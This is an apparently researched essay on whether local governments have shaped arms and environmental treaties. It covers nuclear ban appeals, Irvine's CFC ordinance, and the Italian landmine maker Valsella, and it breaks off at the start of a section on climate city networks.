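The TPNW entered into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. By then, campaigners had started to use city councils to press for more ratifications. In August 2018 Baltimore and Los Angeles unanimously passed resolutions supporting the treaty. According to the American group Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR, 2018), these resolutions inspired the Cities Appeal, which ICAN launched that November. A city that endorses the appeal welcomes the treaty and calls on its national government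 to join. ICAN (2019) also suggests that cities tell their governments about the endorsement and keep their money out of companies that make nuclear weapons.

Hundreds of municipalities have endorsed the appeal. Melbourne, Sydney and Toronto were among the first, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *ICAN Cities appeal launched in Madrid*. ICAN Australia lists West Arnhem, a remote council in Australia's Northern Territory, as having endorsed it in June 2025. In Spain, Granollers City Council's *Building peace* provides a motion for councils to adopt and names those that already have.

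No state is known to have joined the treaty because its cities asked it to. The endorsements are concentrated in countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, and those governments have stayed out. Countries that do join usually have less to give up. In September 2025, Ghana ratified the treaty and Kyrgyzstan signed it, according to ICAN's annual report. Both already belonged to nuclear-weapon-free zones created by regional treaties, so neither had to change its defense policy. Cities in a few of the states that joined may have endorsed the appeal, but their governments had other reasons to join, and Austria and Ireland had led the effort for a treaty before the appeal existed.

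Japan is the best test of what cities can do, because nearly all its municipalities belong to Mayors for Peace. In April 2023, 1,738 of the 1,741 were members, according to the City of Hiroshima, and the number has since risen to 1,740. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have petitioned the prime minister about the TPNW almost every year since 2021. They have asked Japan to at least attend the treaty's meetings as an observer, which a country can do without joining.

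On 30 October 2026 the two mayors met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and handed over another request, described in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *広島・長崎両市長、核禁条約の再検討会議にオブザーバー参加を首相に要請* (2026). They avoided the dispute over deterrence and argued that Japan could share its decades of experience in caring for survivors, since the treaty requires its parties to help victims of nuclear weapons. Takaichi had said in August that the treaty might be a way to a world without nuclear weapons, but that she had to consider what would really be effective for Japan's security.

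The government refused on 24 November. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said that attending "would send the wrong message", because the treaty was inconsistent with Japan's policy of nuclear deterrence. Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, replied that this was clearly contrary to the survivors' wishes, according to the Jiji news agency's report *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the government is even considering an emergency exception to its rule against bringing nuclear weapons into the country.

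Most Japanese people agree with the mayors about the treaty. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,333 people. About 75 percent supported the treaty, 17.7 percent opposed it and 7.3 percent were undecided. In an experiment within the survey, some respondents read arguments against the treaty like those the Japanese government makes, but these did not turn the public against it. If three-quarters of voters already agree with the mayors, another petition or a few more member cities will not add much. The government appears to believe that few people will change their vote over the treaty and that joining would endanger the alliance with the United States.

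The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. The parties adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they called nuclear deterrence a fallacy and urged all other states to join, as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported. Japan was absent from the discussion of victim assistance, to which the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had wanted it to contribute.

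### American resolutions since 2017

The United States opposes the TPNW, and American campaigners have again turned to their local councils. At a Harvard seminar, Stephen Herzog, who co-wrote the Japanese survey, asked what they hope to achieve there and whether it is effective, given that nuclear policy is made at the highest and most secret levels of the federal government. The Belfer Center's notice for the seminar, *Does Nuclear Disarmament Activism Work?*, shows a nuclear-free zone sign from Berkeley in 1986.

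The main current campaign, Back from the Brink, uses a model resolution to urge the United States to seek a verifiable agreement with other nuclear-armed states to eliminate their arsenals. It also urges the government to give up the option of using nuclear weapons first, end the president's sole authority to launch them, take them off high alert and cancel the plan to replace the whole arsenal. More than 80 cities, towns, counties and states had passed a version of the resolution by June 2026, far fewer than the 370 city councils that endorsed the nuclear freeze by the end of 1983.

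The difference is just as large in Congress. The House passed the freeze resolution in 1983. A House resolution containing the whole Back from the Brink program, introduced in April 2025, had 58 co-sponsors after fourteen months, and a similar Senate resolution had eight. The campaign admits in its guide for mayors that the current Congress will not adopt either, but calls them important tools for education and organizing. That is a reasonable use for a resolution, but the campaign's local votes have not yet moved national policy even as far as the freeze did.

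The anthropologist Hirokazu Miyazaki visited many of the cities that had passed these resolutions. In *City leaders speak out against nuclear weapons*, he calls the resolutions largely symbolic and says that many councils had done little afterwards. He thinks they are still useful because they give local politicians a mandate to speak. For example, Maria Hadden, who sponsored Chicago's 2021 resolution, addressed delegates at a meeting of the TPNW's parties in New York in March 2025. The US government had no delegates there.

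The United States Conference of Mayors, which represents more than 1,500 cities, each with over 30,000 people, has a bigger audience. For 21 years in a row, its annual meeting has adopted a resolution from members of Mayors for Peace, and each one becomes the association's official policy. These resolutions are often about current diplomacy. In 2024 the mayors condemned Russia's nuclear threats and asked Washington to reduce tensions with China (Hart, 2024, *US Mayors for Peace Call for Dialogue*). Quentin Hart, then mayor of Waterloo, Iowa, sponsored that resolution. In June 2026, four months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, the mayors asked the administration to lead a global effort to halt the arms race. They also asked it to weigh the cost of new weapons against what American cities need.

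On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to pursue dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promise came after the mayors' resolution and resembles part of what they wanted, but arms control experts and other governments had been asking for similar steps, and nobody has produced evidence that the mayors influenced it. Over the 21 years of these resolutions, the United States has kept modernizing its arsenal under presidents of both parties.

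### Contracts and pension funds

Some American campaigners think councils should use their own powers. NuclearBan.US asks towns to "align" themselves with the TPNW as if they were parties to it. To be fully aligned, a town must have no public investments in the 26 companies that the group lists as nuclear weapons makers, buy nothing from them, and prohibit other nuclear weapons work as far as it can. Six small towns in Massachusetts have passed resolutions to do this. The group also gave a certificate of alignment to Northampton, which is in the part of the state where the freeze campaign began.

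In its October 2023 resolution, Madison, Wisconsin, included a review of city contracts with companies linked to nuclear weapons. Miyazaki found only a handful of resolutions with such a measure. He prefers them to resolutions that only state a position because they give city staff continuing work.

Spokane, Washington, passed a binding ordinance on 7 November 2022, after three years of work by campaigners and council members. *Make Your Town a Nuclear-Free Zone* (Swanson, 2023) prints the text from its first reading. The ordinance bans the production of nuclear weapons in the city and bars the city from giving contracts to companies that make them. Contractors must sign a notarized statement that they do not make nuclear weapons. Each year the city must also choose a published list of weapons makers to guide its staff, which should help avoid Oakland's mistake of relying on companies' own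 declarations. The council can waive the rule if the city cannot reasonably get a necessary product elsewhere. Residents can sue to enforce the ordinance and recover their legal costs if they win.

The draft also says that nothing in it infringes on Congress's power to provide for the common defense. The judge who struck down Oakland's ordinance relied on that power, so the clause may make a federal lawsuit less likely. It also limits what the ordinance can do, because almost all American nuclear weapons work is for the federal government. One of the campaigners told Swanson that the ordinance had "passed legal muster", but he did not mention a court ruling. The draft only requires the council to consider a responsible policy on investments.

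New York City has much more money invested. In December 2021 its council passed a resolution that endorsed the ICAN Cities Appeal and called on the comptroller, who manages investments for the city's pension funds, to have the funds divest from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons. The council could only request this, because each fund's trustees decide on its investments. The council also passed a law to set up an advisory committee on nuclear disarmament.

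Campaigners hope that divestment will spread the treaty's stigma to companies in countries that have not joined. ICAN says it has worked with investors who manage trillions in assets to support the treaty, and a large pension fund could add to that pressure. But the federal government is the biggest customer of American nuclear weapons makers, and it pays for their work whether or not cities own their shares. Physicians for Social Responsibility estimates that American nuclear weapons programs cost $137 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. Divestment by cities would affect what the government could buy only if it made it much harder for these companies to raise money or recruit staff, and there is little sign that it has.

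## City bans on ozone-destroying chemicals

Few cities had any nuclear weapons work to ban, but in the 1980s almost every city in the industrialized world used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators, air conditioners and foam packaging contained them, and electronics factories cleaned circuit boards with them. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet rays, and the extra radiation that gets through causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974. About ten years later, British scientists detected a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica, according to Pacific Standard's *The Drastic Steps Irvine, California, Took to Reduce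 Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

In September 1987 more than two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited how much of the ozone-destroying chemicals each country could produce and consume. According to the Berkeley Municipal Code's *Findings and purpose*, from a 1991 ordinance, countries had to cut CFCs to half of their 1986 level by 1998 and, from 1992, hold production of halons (used in fire extinguishers) at the 1986 level. The United States ratified the treaty on 21 April 1988, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. It did not yet require countries to eliminate CFCs.

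### Irvine's ordinance

On 30 May 1989 Larry Agran, the mayor of Irvine and a leader of the municipal foreign policy movement, proposed a law banning nearly all ozone-destroying chemicals in the city. He knew Rowland, and he told reporters it was fitting for Irvine to act because so much of the pioneering research was done there. The council approved the ordinance four to one in July, according to the newspaper report *Irvine council votes landmark ban on all chemicals that harm ozone*. It took effect on 1 July 1990.

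Companies could no longer use the chemicals to manufacture, clean, degrease or sterilize products. The ordinance also banned food packaging and building insulation made with CFCs. Mechanics had usually let the refrigerant escape when they repaired an air conditioner, but the ordinance required them to capture and recycle it. The proposal described in the Los Angeles Times' *Going on the Offense Over Ozone* (1989) also barred people from buying refrigerant for their own cars unless they had an approved recycling system.

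The proposal exempted research on the chemicals, hospitals that used them for sterilization, defense contractors, and makers of federally regulated medical products. Other companies could apply for an exemption if no substitute existed, or if their emissions were so small that replacing the chemicals would cost too much. The Los Angeles Times' *Council Enacts Rules on Emissions Ban* reported that these companies had to recycle the chemicals until they found an alternative. The city charged $50 an hour to review each application. Companies that broke the law faced fines of up to $500 a day, and their officers faced up to six months in jail, according to the Roanoke Times' *City Ozone Ordinance Takes Effect* (1990).

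The Chamber of Commerce asked the council to make the program voluntary. The Los Angeles Times' *Council Gives Final OK to Ozone-Protection Law* reported Agran's reply that "you can have voluntary noncompliance". In practice, the city relied more on advice than on fines. It hired Michael Brown, a former analyst at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to run the program, appointed a committee of engineers and business experts to look into substitutes, and held workshops for local companies.

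The cost depended on the business. City officials estimated that a recycling machine would cost a repair shop between $3,000 and $5,000, and one service station manager expected drivers to go to neighboring Costa Mesa if prices rose. Western Digital, which made computer components, spent $200,000 to replace its CFC solvent with a water-based process. The new process was slightly cheaper to run, and the company expected to recover the money within about a year. But it had made the change before Agran announced his proposal, mainly to save money, though it also expected some kind of restrictions.

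Emissions in Irvine fell by 36 percent in 1990, but the ordinance did not cause all of the decline. Bentley Laboratories, a medical device maker and the largest emitter in Orange County, cut its emissions from 89,000 pounds in 1987 to 50,000 by 1990. Its spokesman said that CFCs had become more expensive and that the cut "would have happened anyway". A tax that Congress put on CFCs in 1989 probably caused part of the price increase. Brown and Allison Hart, then the city manager, argued in a 1992 article that companies had started looking for alternatives because they knew the council vote was coming. That is plausible, but both had helped run the program.

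In November 1995 the council planned to repeal the ordinance because state and federal rules had become stricter. Paula Werner, the only member left from the original council, said in the Los Angeles Times' *City to Repeal Its Landmark Ozone Law* that the ordinance had turned out to be good for business. Rowland had won a Nobel Prize the month before.

### Other local rules and the accord between cities

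Most local laws were narrower than Irvine's. Berkeley, Portland and Los Angeles banned foam containers or other foam products made with CFCs. These bans required little change from the industry, because manufacturers of foam food containers had announced in April 1988 that they would stop using CFCs, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Salem, Oregon, voted against a foam ban. State legislatures targeted car air conditioners, the largest American source of ozone damage. Vermont banned CFCs in them starting with the 1993 model year, and Hawaii banned the cartridges that drivers used to refill them.

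A few cities followed Irvine more closely. Newark, New Jersey, passed a comprehensive ban in October 1990, and Berkeley passed one in 1991. Berkeley had tried to prohibit nuclear weapons work in 1986, but the Berkeley Municipal Code's *Prohibition on the use of ozone-depleting compounds in manufacturing* (1991) exempted manufacturers whose military contracts required the chemicals. The exemption made a dispute like Oakland's with the federal government much less likely.

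Agran wanted other cities to join in. He told *The New York Times* in 1989 that he hoped "to prod our national government and international bodies" into acting faster. That July, officials from two dozen American and Canadian cities met at the university in Irvine, where Rowland briefed them on the science. The conference program, *Ozone Depletion; the Greenhouse Effect* (1989), dates the meeting to 21 and 22 July. The officials adopted a two-page Stratospheric Protection Accord, which called on local governments everywhere to ban ozone-destroying compounds by 1992 unless no alternative was available. It also called for recycling the chemicals in existing equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *24 Cities Create Group to Protect Ozone Layer*.

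The organizer, Jeb Brugmann, who worked for Agran's Center for Innovative Diplomacy, later compared the idea to an intercity treaty. The accord was a resolution, so each council still had to pass its own law.

### Why governments tightened the treaty in London

In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to end the production and import of CFCs by 2000, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. The changes, known as the London Amendment, also set a 2005 deadline for phasing out methyl chloroform, a common solvent, and gave developing countries up to ten years longer.

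Irvine acted too late to have set the American position. On 16 March 1989, more than two months before Agran announced his proposal, the *Congressional Record* reprinted an article headlined "Bush Endorses Phasing Out CFC's by Year 2000", according to its index. European governments also agreed to faster cuts that month. Some of the foam bans were older, but they covered packaging that the industry was already changing.

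New scientific findings are a better explanation. By 1988 researchers had found ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, where most CFC users lived, as well as over Antarctica. Scientists meeting in the Netherlands confirmed the losses that October, and cutting CFCs to half of the 1986 level no longer looked like a safe target.

The industry had also changed its position. In March 1988 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making the chemicals as substitutes became available, three weeks after refusing to do so. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) points out that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that DuPont had promising alternatives to sell. An international phase-out would force customers to switch to them. The paper also argues that the threat of domestic regulation influenced DuPont, but this argument concerns the company's role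 in shaping the original treaty, which governments signed two years before Irvine acted.

Developing countries were the main obstacle to a faster timetable. They had opposed one in March 1989 because of the cost of substitutes and doubts about the science. In London, the richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay, which was the responsibility of national treasuries.

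In April 1990, two months before the London meeting, Agran's group and the city of Los Angeles co-sponsored a summit of local governments to press national governments to approve stronger accords, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. But no London negotiator is known to have said that a city's law or the cities' accord affected what a government asked for or accepted. National positions were also already moving the same way for other reasons, so the case that cities influenced the London Amendment is weak.

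### What the manufacturers said about local rules

CFC manufacturers paid attention to local laws. In May 1989 Kevin Fay, who ran their lobbying group, the Alliance for a Responsible CFC Policy, said he had not heard of Irvine's proposal. But he complained that local governments would create havoc by passing their own versions of the treaty, and said they should limit their own use of CFCs instead.

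Brugmann (2012) claims in *ICLEI History 1989-1992* that this worry changed federal law. Brugmann writes that the major manufacturers told the White House they would accept nationwide regulation if Congress stopped states and cities from regulating the chemicals separately. The administration put this restriction on states and cities into its clean air bill, but Senator Al Gore moved to strike it, and the Senate agreed by 72 votes to 18.

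Brugmann, who was involved in the campaign, wrote about it more than twenty years later and got some details wrong. He says the cities' project was a response to American reluctance to ratify the Montreal Protocol, but the United States had ratified it more than a year before the cities met. He also puts their July meeting in August.

The law that President Bush signed in November 1990 fits part of his story. According to the U.S. Code, it barred state and local governments for two years from enforcing rules on the design of new appliances to protect the ozone layer. It otherwise left them free to adopt stricter ozone rules, as they could for other kinds of air pollution. So Congress considered local rules and pre-empted only a few, though it is unclear from the text who asked for this.

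The same law contained several measures like Irvine's. From July 1992, it made it illegal to knowingly release CFC refrigerant while repairing or disposing of an appliance (Garrett and Winner, 1992, *Stratospheric Ozone Protection*). The law also required certified mechanics for car air conditioners and banned some nonessential products. Congress may have borrowed from Irvine, but Vermont and Hawaii had also passed relevant laws, and recycling refrigerant was an obvious way to reduce emissions. In any case, Congress passed the law four months after the London meeting.

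### A local law as a trial of a treaty rule

Agran's ordinance could have helped in a more modest way, by showing governments that a phase-out was workable. Agran estimated that Irvine produced only about a thousandth of the world's emissions, so the ordinance's direct effect on the ozone layer was tiny. But industry had warned that a phase-out would be expensive and disruptive, and a city that managed without CFCs would be evidence against those warnings.

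Irvine's ordinance restricted the use of ozone-destroying chemicals, while the treaty restricts their supply by limiting what countries produce and import. The ordinance could therefore show whether factories and repair shops would cope as CFCs became scarce, but not whether chemical companies could make enough of the substitutes. The exemptions also made the test easier, because they covered many of the uses where CFCs were hardest to replace.

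To show that Irvine's law worked, someone would need to compare emissions, costs, and business departures there with those in a similar group of companies in a city without such a law, perhaps Costa Mesa. Irvine has figures for its own emissions, and there is no evidence that the ordinance substantially harmed business. But without a comparison, it is hard to separate the ordinance's effect from that of higher CFC prices and better substitutes.

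A successful trial would influence a treaty only if negotiators learned the results in time and used them. Irvine's law took effect on 1 July 1990, just after the London meeting ended, so the negotiators had no results to use. At most, they could have noticed that a city with many electronics companies had been willing to pass the law. Results could still have influenced the federal recycling rules, which the EPA was still writing in 1991. The agency knew about Irvine and described several of the other city laws in a report. A passage in its rulemaking files that relied on Irvine's experience would be good evidence that the trial had influenced national policy, but none has been found.

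In Berkeley, by contrast, the treaty clearly influenced the city by giving its council a reason to act. In the findings of its 1991 ordinance, the council cited the treaty's limits and argued that local companies would gain a competitive advantage by switching from the chemicals before the national and international deadlines.

### From the ozone accord to ICLEI

The July 1989 meeting led to a lasting organization. Brugmann recalls that Noel Brown, the North American representative of the UN Environment Programme, phoned Agran that evening to offer support. Agran told Brugmann that they would need an international secretariat to coordinate local campaigns, and Brugmann wrote one into his plans. In August he proposed to Brown that they hold a conference of city leaders at UN headquarters in New York.

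The World Congress of Local Governments for a Sustainable Future met there from 5 to 8 September 1990, with more than 400 local representatives from 42 countries. Its funders included charitable foundations, Dow Chemical and a trade association of electric utilities. On the last day the delegates adopted the charter of the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives (ICLEI), a city network that later represented local governments at the UN climate talks.

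Documents from the time support Brugmann's account of ICLEI's origins. In December 1990 the Center for Innovative Diplomacy wrote to John Chatfield, the British local politician who chaired the new council, that the Center was pleased to have helped create it. ICLEI chose Toronto for its world headquarters. Its first official member was Newark, which had passed its own CFC ban the previous October.

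## The landmine ban and the Italian town that made mines

Irvine's companies used CFCs but did not produce them, whereas Valsella, a company in the small town of Castenedolo, near Brescia in northern Italy, produced anti-personnel mines. These mines explode when someone steps on them or comes close. In the 1990s some of Valsella's workers and neighbors turned against the mines, while campaigners and governments elsewhere worked toward the 1997 treaty that bans them.

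### Negotiating outside the UN

In October 1992 six organizations, including Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Jody Williams coordinated the campaign, which grew to more than 1,000 groups in over 60 countries. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, recalled that most governments and armies had called the idea of a ban utopian. A profile on the Nobel Prize website, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, lists human rights, veterans', medical, religious and several other kinds of member groups, but no cities.

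The first results were limits on exports. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called on countries to stop exporting anti-personnel mines, and by the following September the United States, France, Germany and several others had done so, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines* (1994). Some of these moratoria required little change. Britain's, for example, covered only mines that do not self-destruct, which it had not exported since 1985. Many campaigners thought that poorer countries would respond to export limits by making their own cheap mines. They wanted a total ban, under which any use would be an obvious breach and stigmatize whoever was responsible. In 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass one.

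Governments were meanwhile reviewing a 1980 UN convention that regulated mines without banning them. The review ended in May 1996 with a weak revision. *Norme per la messa al bando delle mine antipersona* (Chiavacci, Aloisio and colleagues, 1996), a bill in the Italian parliament, objected that the new rules would take nine years to apply, included no verification and still allowed "intelligent" mines that were supposed to disarm themselves. It reported that 31 countries had by then declared their own bans.

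The UN's permanent disarmament conference in Geneva worked by consensus, so any member could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada instead held a meeting of sympathetic governments and campaigners in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting governments to return the next year to sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its parties from using, making, stockpiling or trading anti-personnel mines. It took effect on 1 March 1999. By then 133 countries had signed it and 63 of them had ratified it, but the United States, Russia and China had done neither, according to Quaresima's *Mai più mine anti-uomo* (1999).

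### A company already in trouble

A group of businessmen with links to Italy's Defense Ministry founded Valsella in 1969. Former employees started the country's two other mine makers, Misar and Tecnovar. Valsella's best customer was Iraq, which bought more than $110 million worth of mines under export permits issued during the first years of its war with Iran. In 1983 Valsella was the most profitable company in Brescia, according to Tombola's *“Il successore”. Un commento storico-critico* (2017).

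Valsella was in decline well before the local protests. Police arrested its managers in 1987 over illegal sales to Iraq. At their trial in 1991 they admitted irregularities in a plea bargain, though Italy's highest court later acquitted them of the most serious charges. The Iran-Iraq War had ended in 1988, and in 1990 Parliament passed a much stricter law on arms exports. Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia*, the Landmine Monitor's regional survey for 1999, lists no exports by Valsella after 1992. A ban on mines would therefore have cost Italy far less in 1994 than ten years earlier.

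### What happened first

Franca Faita, a worker and union delegate at Valsella, wrote that for years she had thought of the mines as pieces of plastic to put together. Campaigners made her understand what they were for. In a letter printed in Campagna Italiana Contro le Mine's *Newsletter* (2005), she said the workers had found it hard to accept that they had to stop, because they would lose their wages. Italian unions had already campaigned to convert other arms factories to civilian work, according to PeaceLink, an Italian peace network, which lists Valsella among the later campaigns.

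Fabio Corazzina, a priest who grew up in Castenedolo, joined thousands of people walking there from Brescia to denounce the company and support its conversion. He recalled feeling suddenly sad when he reached the square, because the town had so easily accepted what it made.

The dates do not show that this protest produced the national moratorium. In November 1993 the government stopped authorizing exports of anti-personnel mines, as Italy later reported to the United Nations. On 2 August 1994 the government adopted a moratorium on producing and trading them. The same month, the Senate passed a motion telling the government to end production and support affected workers. The campaign's newsletter dates the march and a union meeting at the plant to 1994 but gives no month. The unions had announced their support for a ban by September. Some of the local protest may therefore have come after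 the moratorium, and all of these 1994 events came after the export ban.

There is also no good evidence that Castenedolo's council voted against the mines. Tombola's history and the campaign's newsletter both discuss the town but do not mention such a vote, and neither does the 1996 bill. The documented local action came from workers, their unions, priests and other residents.

The workers could still have influenced the moratorium. Italy stopped both production and exports, while most other governments had stopped only exports. The Senate also wanted help for the people who would lose work. Politicians usually defend an arms factory by pointing to its jobs, but that argument was weaker if the factory's own unions backed a ban. Italy had another reason to act that summer, though, because in July it had hosted a summit in Naples where the G7 group of large economies made landmines a priority.

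Politicians at the time credited a wider movement. According to the Chamber of Deputies' record of its debate on the 1980 convention, Emma Bonino, who presented the ratification bill, spoke of a great international and national mobilization against mines. Chiavacci and colleagues mentioned the hundreds of thousands of signatures the Italian campaign had collected. Human Rights Watch attributes the change of policy to the industry's economic crisis, the 1990 export law and the new international movement, and says public pressure dealt the industry its final blow. It helped found the international campaign and so had an interest in crediting public pressure, but the first two causes it lists had nothing to do with the campaign.

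### Italy and the treaty

The Italian government came late to the Ottawa negotiations. In January 1997 Foreign Minister Lamberto Dini still preferred the Geneva conference, and warned against "a narrowly based regime that excludes the most important countries". Italy committed to Ottawa only when Geneva was clearly blocked. On 13 June 1997 it renounced anti-personnel mines completely, including their use.

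Parliament had been discussing a national ban since 1995, and several parties had introduced bills. It passed Law 374 on 29 October 1997, five weeks before Italy signed the treaty. *The Italian Law for the Ban of Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1998) describes the law as formalizing Italy's change from a major producer of mines to a leader of international efforts to ban them. This somewhat overstates Italy's diplomatic role, since Dini had doubted the Ottawa approach earlier in 1997.

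The law was stricter than the treaty in some respects. For example, it covered anti-tank mines fitted with devices that set them off when someone tries to move them. The government's first ratification bill would have weakened some of these rules, and the Italian campaign spent months negotiating with ministers, legislators and the military to keep them. Italy ratified the treaty in April 1999. The campaign protected the national law, but there is no sign that Castenedolo affected the treaty's text.

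### The jobs and the patents

Valsella had about 70 employees at its height. In 1996 it proposed two civilian projects to the regional government of Lombardy, one of them for gas generators, and received 790 million lire to help it convert to civilian production. It carried out neither project, and the region sued to get the money back. Angelo Faccinetti reported this in *L'Unità*, an Italian newspaper, on the same page as Quaresima's article.

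The owners decided to sell the company instead. They offered the union a deal in which Valsella would change hands and give up military work, provided it could first sell some of its patents. An Austrian company wanted the design of an anti-tank mine that was easy to turn into an anti-personnel one. A Spanish company wanted a machine for scattering mines. At a meeting, the workers refused the deal, although they risked losing their jobs for good.

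According to Faccinetti, this persuaded the company. The final agreement set up a joint "ethics committee" to hand over the remaining weapons to the Defense Ministry and destroy the molds and designs. The workers may not have been the only reason the company agreed. Human Rights Watch says the sale talks took place between June and October 1997, when Parliament was preparing the national ban, and the 1996 bill had proposed making it a crime to transfer mine patents. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether any of the individual sales had gone through.

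Still, the refusal addressed the production of Italian-designed mines abroad, which closing the factory would not have stopped. Egypt had assembled more than 1.2 million mines from Tecnovar's designs and parts, and in 1996 a UN investigator found mines of that type among weapons confiscated from Hutu armed groups from Rwanda. Misar had licensed its designs to companies in Spain and Greece, which could keep making the mines even if production in Italy ended.

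The new owners of the Castenedolo plant planned to assemble electric and methane-powered cars there and to employ the remaining workers. But in late 1997, as the campaign received the Nobel Peace Prize, Faita wrote that the workers were struggling to survive and that nobody came to help them. Tombola calls the conversion a failure, but says the workers' part in it was unique in the recent history of Europe's arms industry.

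Deseret News' *Destroying land mines is daunting task in Italy* (2000) reported that one of Italy's three mine makers had closed and the other two had converted to other industries, but according to Faccinetti, none had converted directly. Tecnovar went bankrupt, and its owner, Vito Alfieri Fontana, opened a smaller factory to make coffee machines. He later cleared mines in Bosnia. Fontana has said he stopped making mines for reasons of conscience, particularly after his son called him a murderer, but Tombola points out that the company was also losing money and had laid off all its workers in 1994.

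The local opposition targeted mines rather than the arms industry as a whole. In 2017 RWM, a German-owned arms company, had its head office in Ghedi, a few miles from Castenedolo. RWM had sold bombs to Saudi Arabia for its war in Yemen.

### Other towns

Other municipal action against mines was modest. The small Italian town of Sant'Angelo in Vado organized a conference on mines with the Red Cross in the late 1990s. In 2008 a town councilor from Padua took part in a school workshop during a campaign against cluster bombs, according to Cluster Munition Coalition's *The Ban Bus in Italy, 31 October 2008* (2008). Neither event was meant to change national policy. Histories of the campaign contain little evidence that councils in Europe or North America passed motions on the treaty.

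It is also unclear how much cities paid for mine clearance. Human Rights Watch lists local authorities among the channels for about $10 million that Italy spent on work such as clearance between 1995 and 1997, but does not say whether any of it was their own money. In a clearer example of local help, a federation of railway workers' unions in Lombardy joined the Italian railways in paying to clear booby traps from a school in Sarajevo, so that 1,200 students could return.

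Parishes may have reached more people than town halls did. When the treaty took effect, the Italian campaign wrote to the country's bishops and priests asking them to ring their church bells.

### A ban without the largest military powers

The treaty needed ratification by any forty countries to take effect, so the United States, Russia and China could not block it by staying out. This was the main advantage of leaving the UN forums. Governments negotiated the later nuclear ban treaty at a UN conference, but it too could take effect without the countries that had nuclear weapons.

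Mines were also a fairly easy weapon to give up. World production was about 10 million mines a year, worth just over $200 million, according to an estimate in another Italian bill in the records of the Camera dei Deputati. Few companies or workers depended on such a small market. Countries that joined could keep most anti-tank mines and every other conventional weapon. They could also protect their own people by clearing minefields, even if the largest powers did nothing.

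The large powers had reasons to stay out of the treaty. China wanted mines to defend its long borders. The United States said it might join by 2006 if the Pentagon found a substitute, but it never joined. The campaigners hoped that stigma would restrain countries outside the treaty, and it may have discouraged some of them from exporting or using mines. But stigma works only if governments care about their reputation, and they are less likely to care when they are fighting a war.

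The treaty's parties clearly succeeded in destroying their stockpiles. Italy reported finishing in 2002, having destroyed 7,112,811 mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. But its ratification law left mines held by NATO forces in Italy under NATO's control, and officers told Human Rights Watch that the government would not press its allies about them.

Mines remain in at least 58 countries and territories, according to Euronews' *At least 58 states and territories contaminated by landmines, UN says* (2026). MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that workers cleared 163 square kilometers and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. But mines and other explosives left by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production.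 Campaigners in the 1990s often cited a rough estimate of 26,000 victims a year. The recent figure counts only recorded cases, so the actual fall may be smaller than these numbers suggest.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, their governments wanted the option of laying mines to slow an attack.

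Ukraine is still a party but says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. A party can normally leave with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop countries from leaving when they were most tempted to use mines. The five countries that left did so in peacetime.

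Local support does not seem to have protected the treaty from withdrawals. National governments and parliaments made those decisions, and there is no record of a city council in any of the five countries changing the outcome. Italy has stayed in, but it has no border with Russia, so its membership is weak evidence that Castenedolo's influence has lasted.

National law gives firmer protection than the treaty, because even if Italy left the treaty, making mines there would remain a crime until Parliament repealed Law 374. Parliament later voted 389 to 0 to ban the financing of companies that make anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions, according to Fisac CGIL's *Approvata legge in contrasto al finanziamento per mine antiuomo*.

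## City networks in the climate negotiations

Few town councils took part in the campaign against landmines, but thousands belong to climate networks with paid staff. Local governments have attended the UN's annual climate conferences since the first one in 1995. These conferences bring together the parties to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. In 2015, after twenty years of lobbying by cities, the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country writes its own pledge to limit emissions.

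### What the networks do

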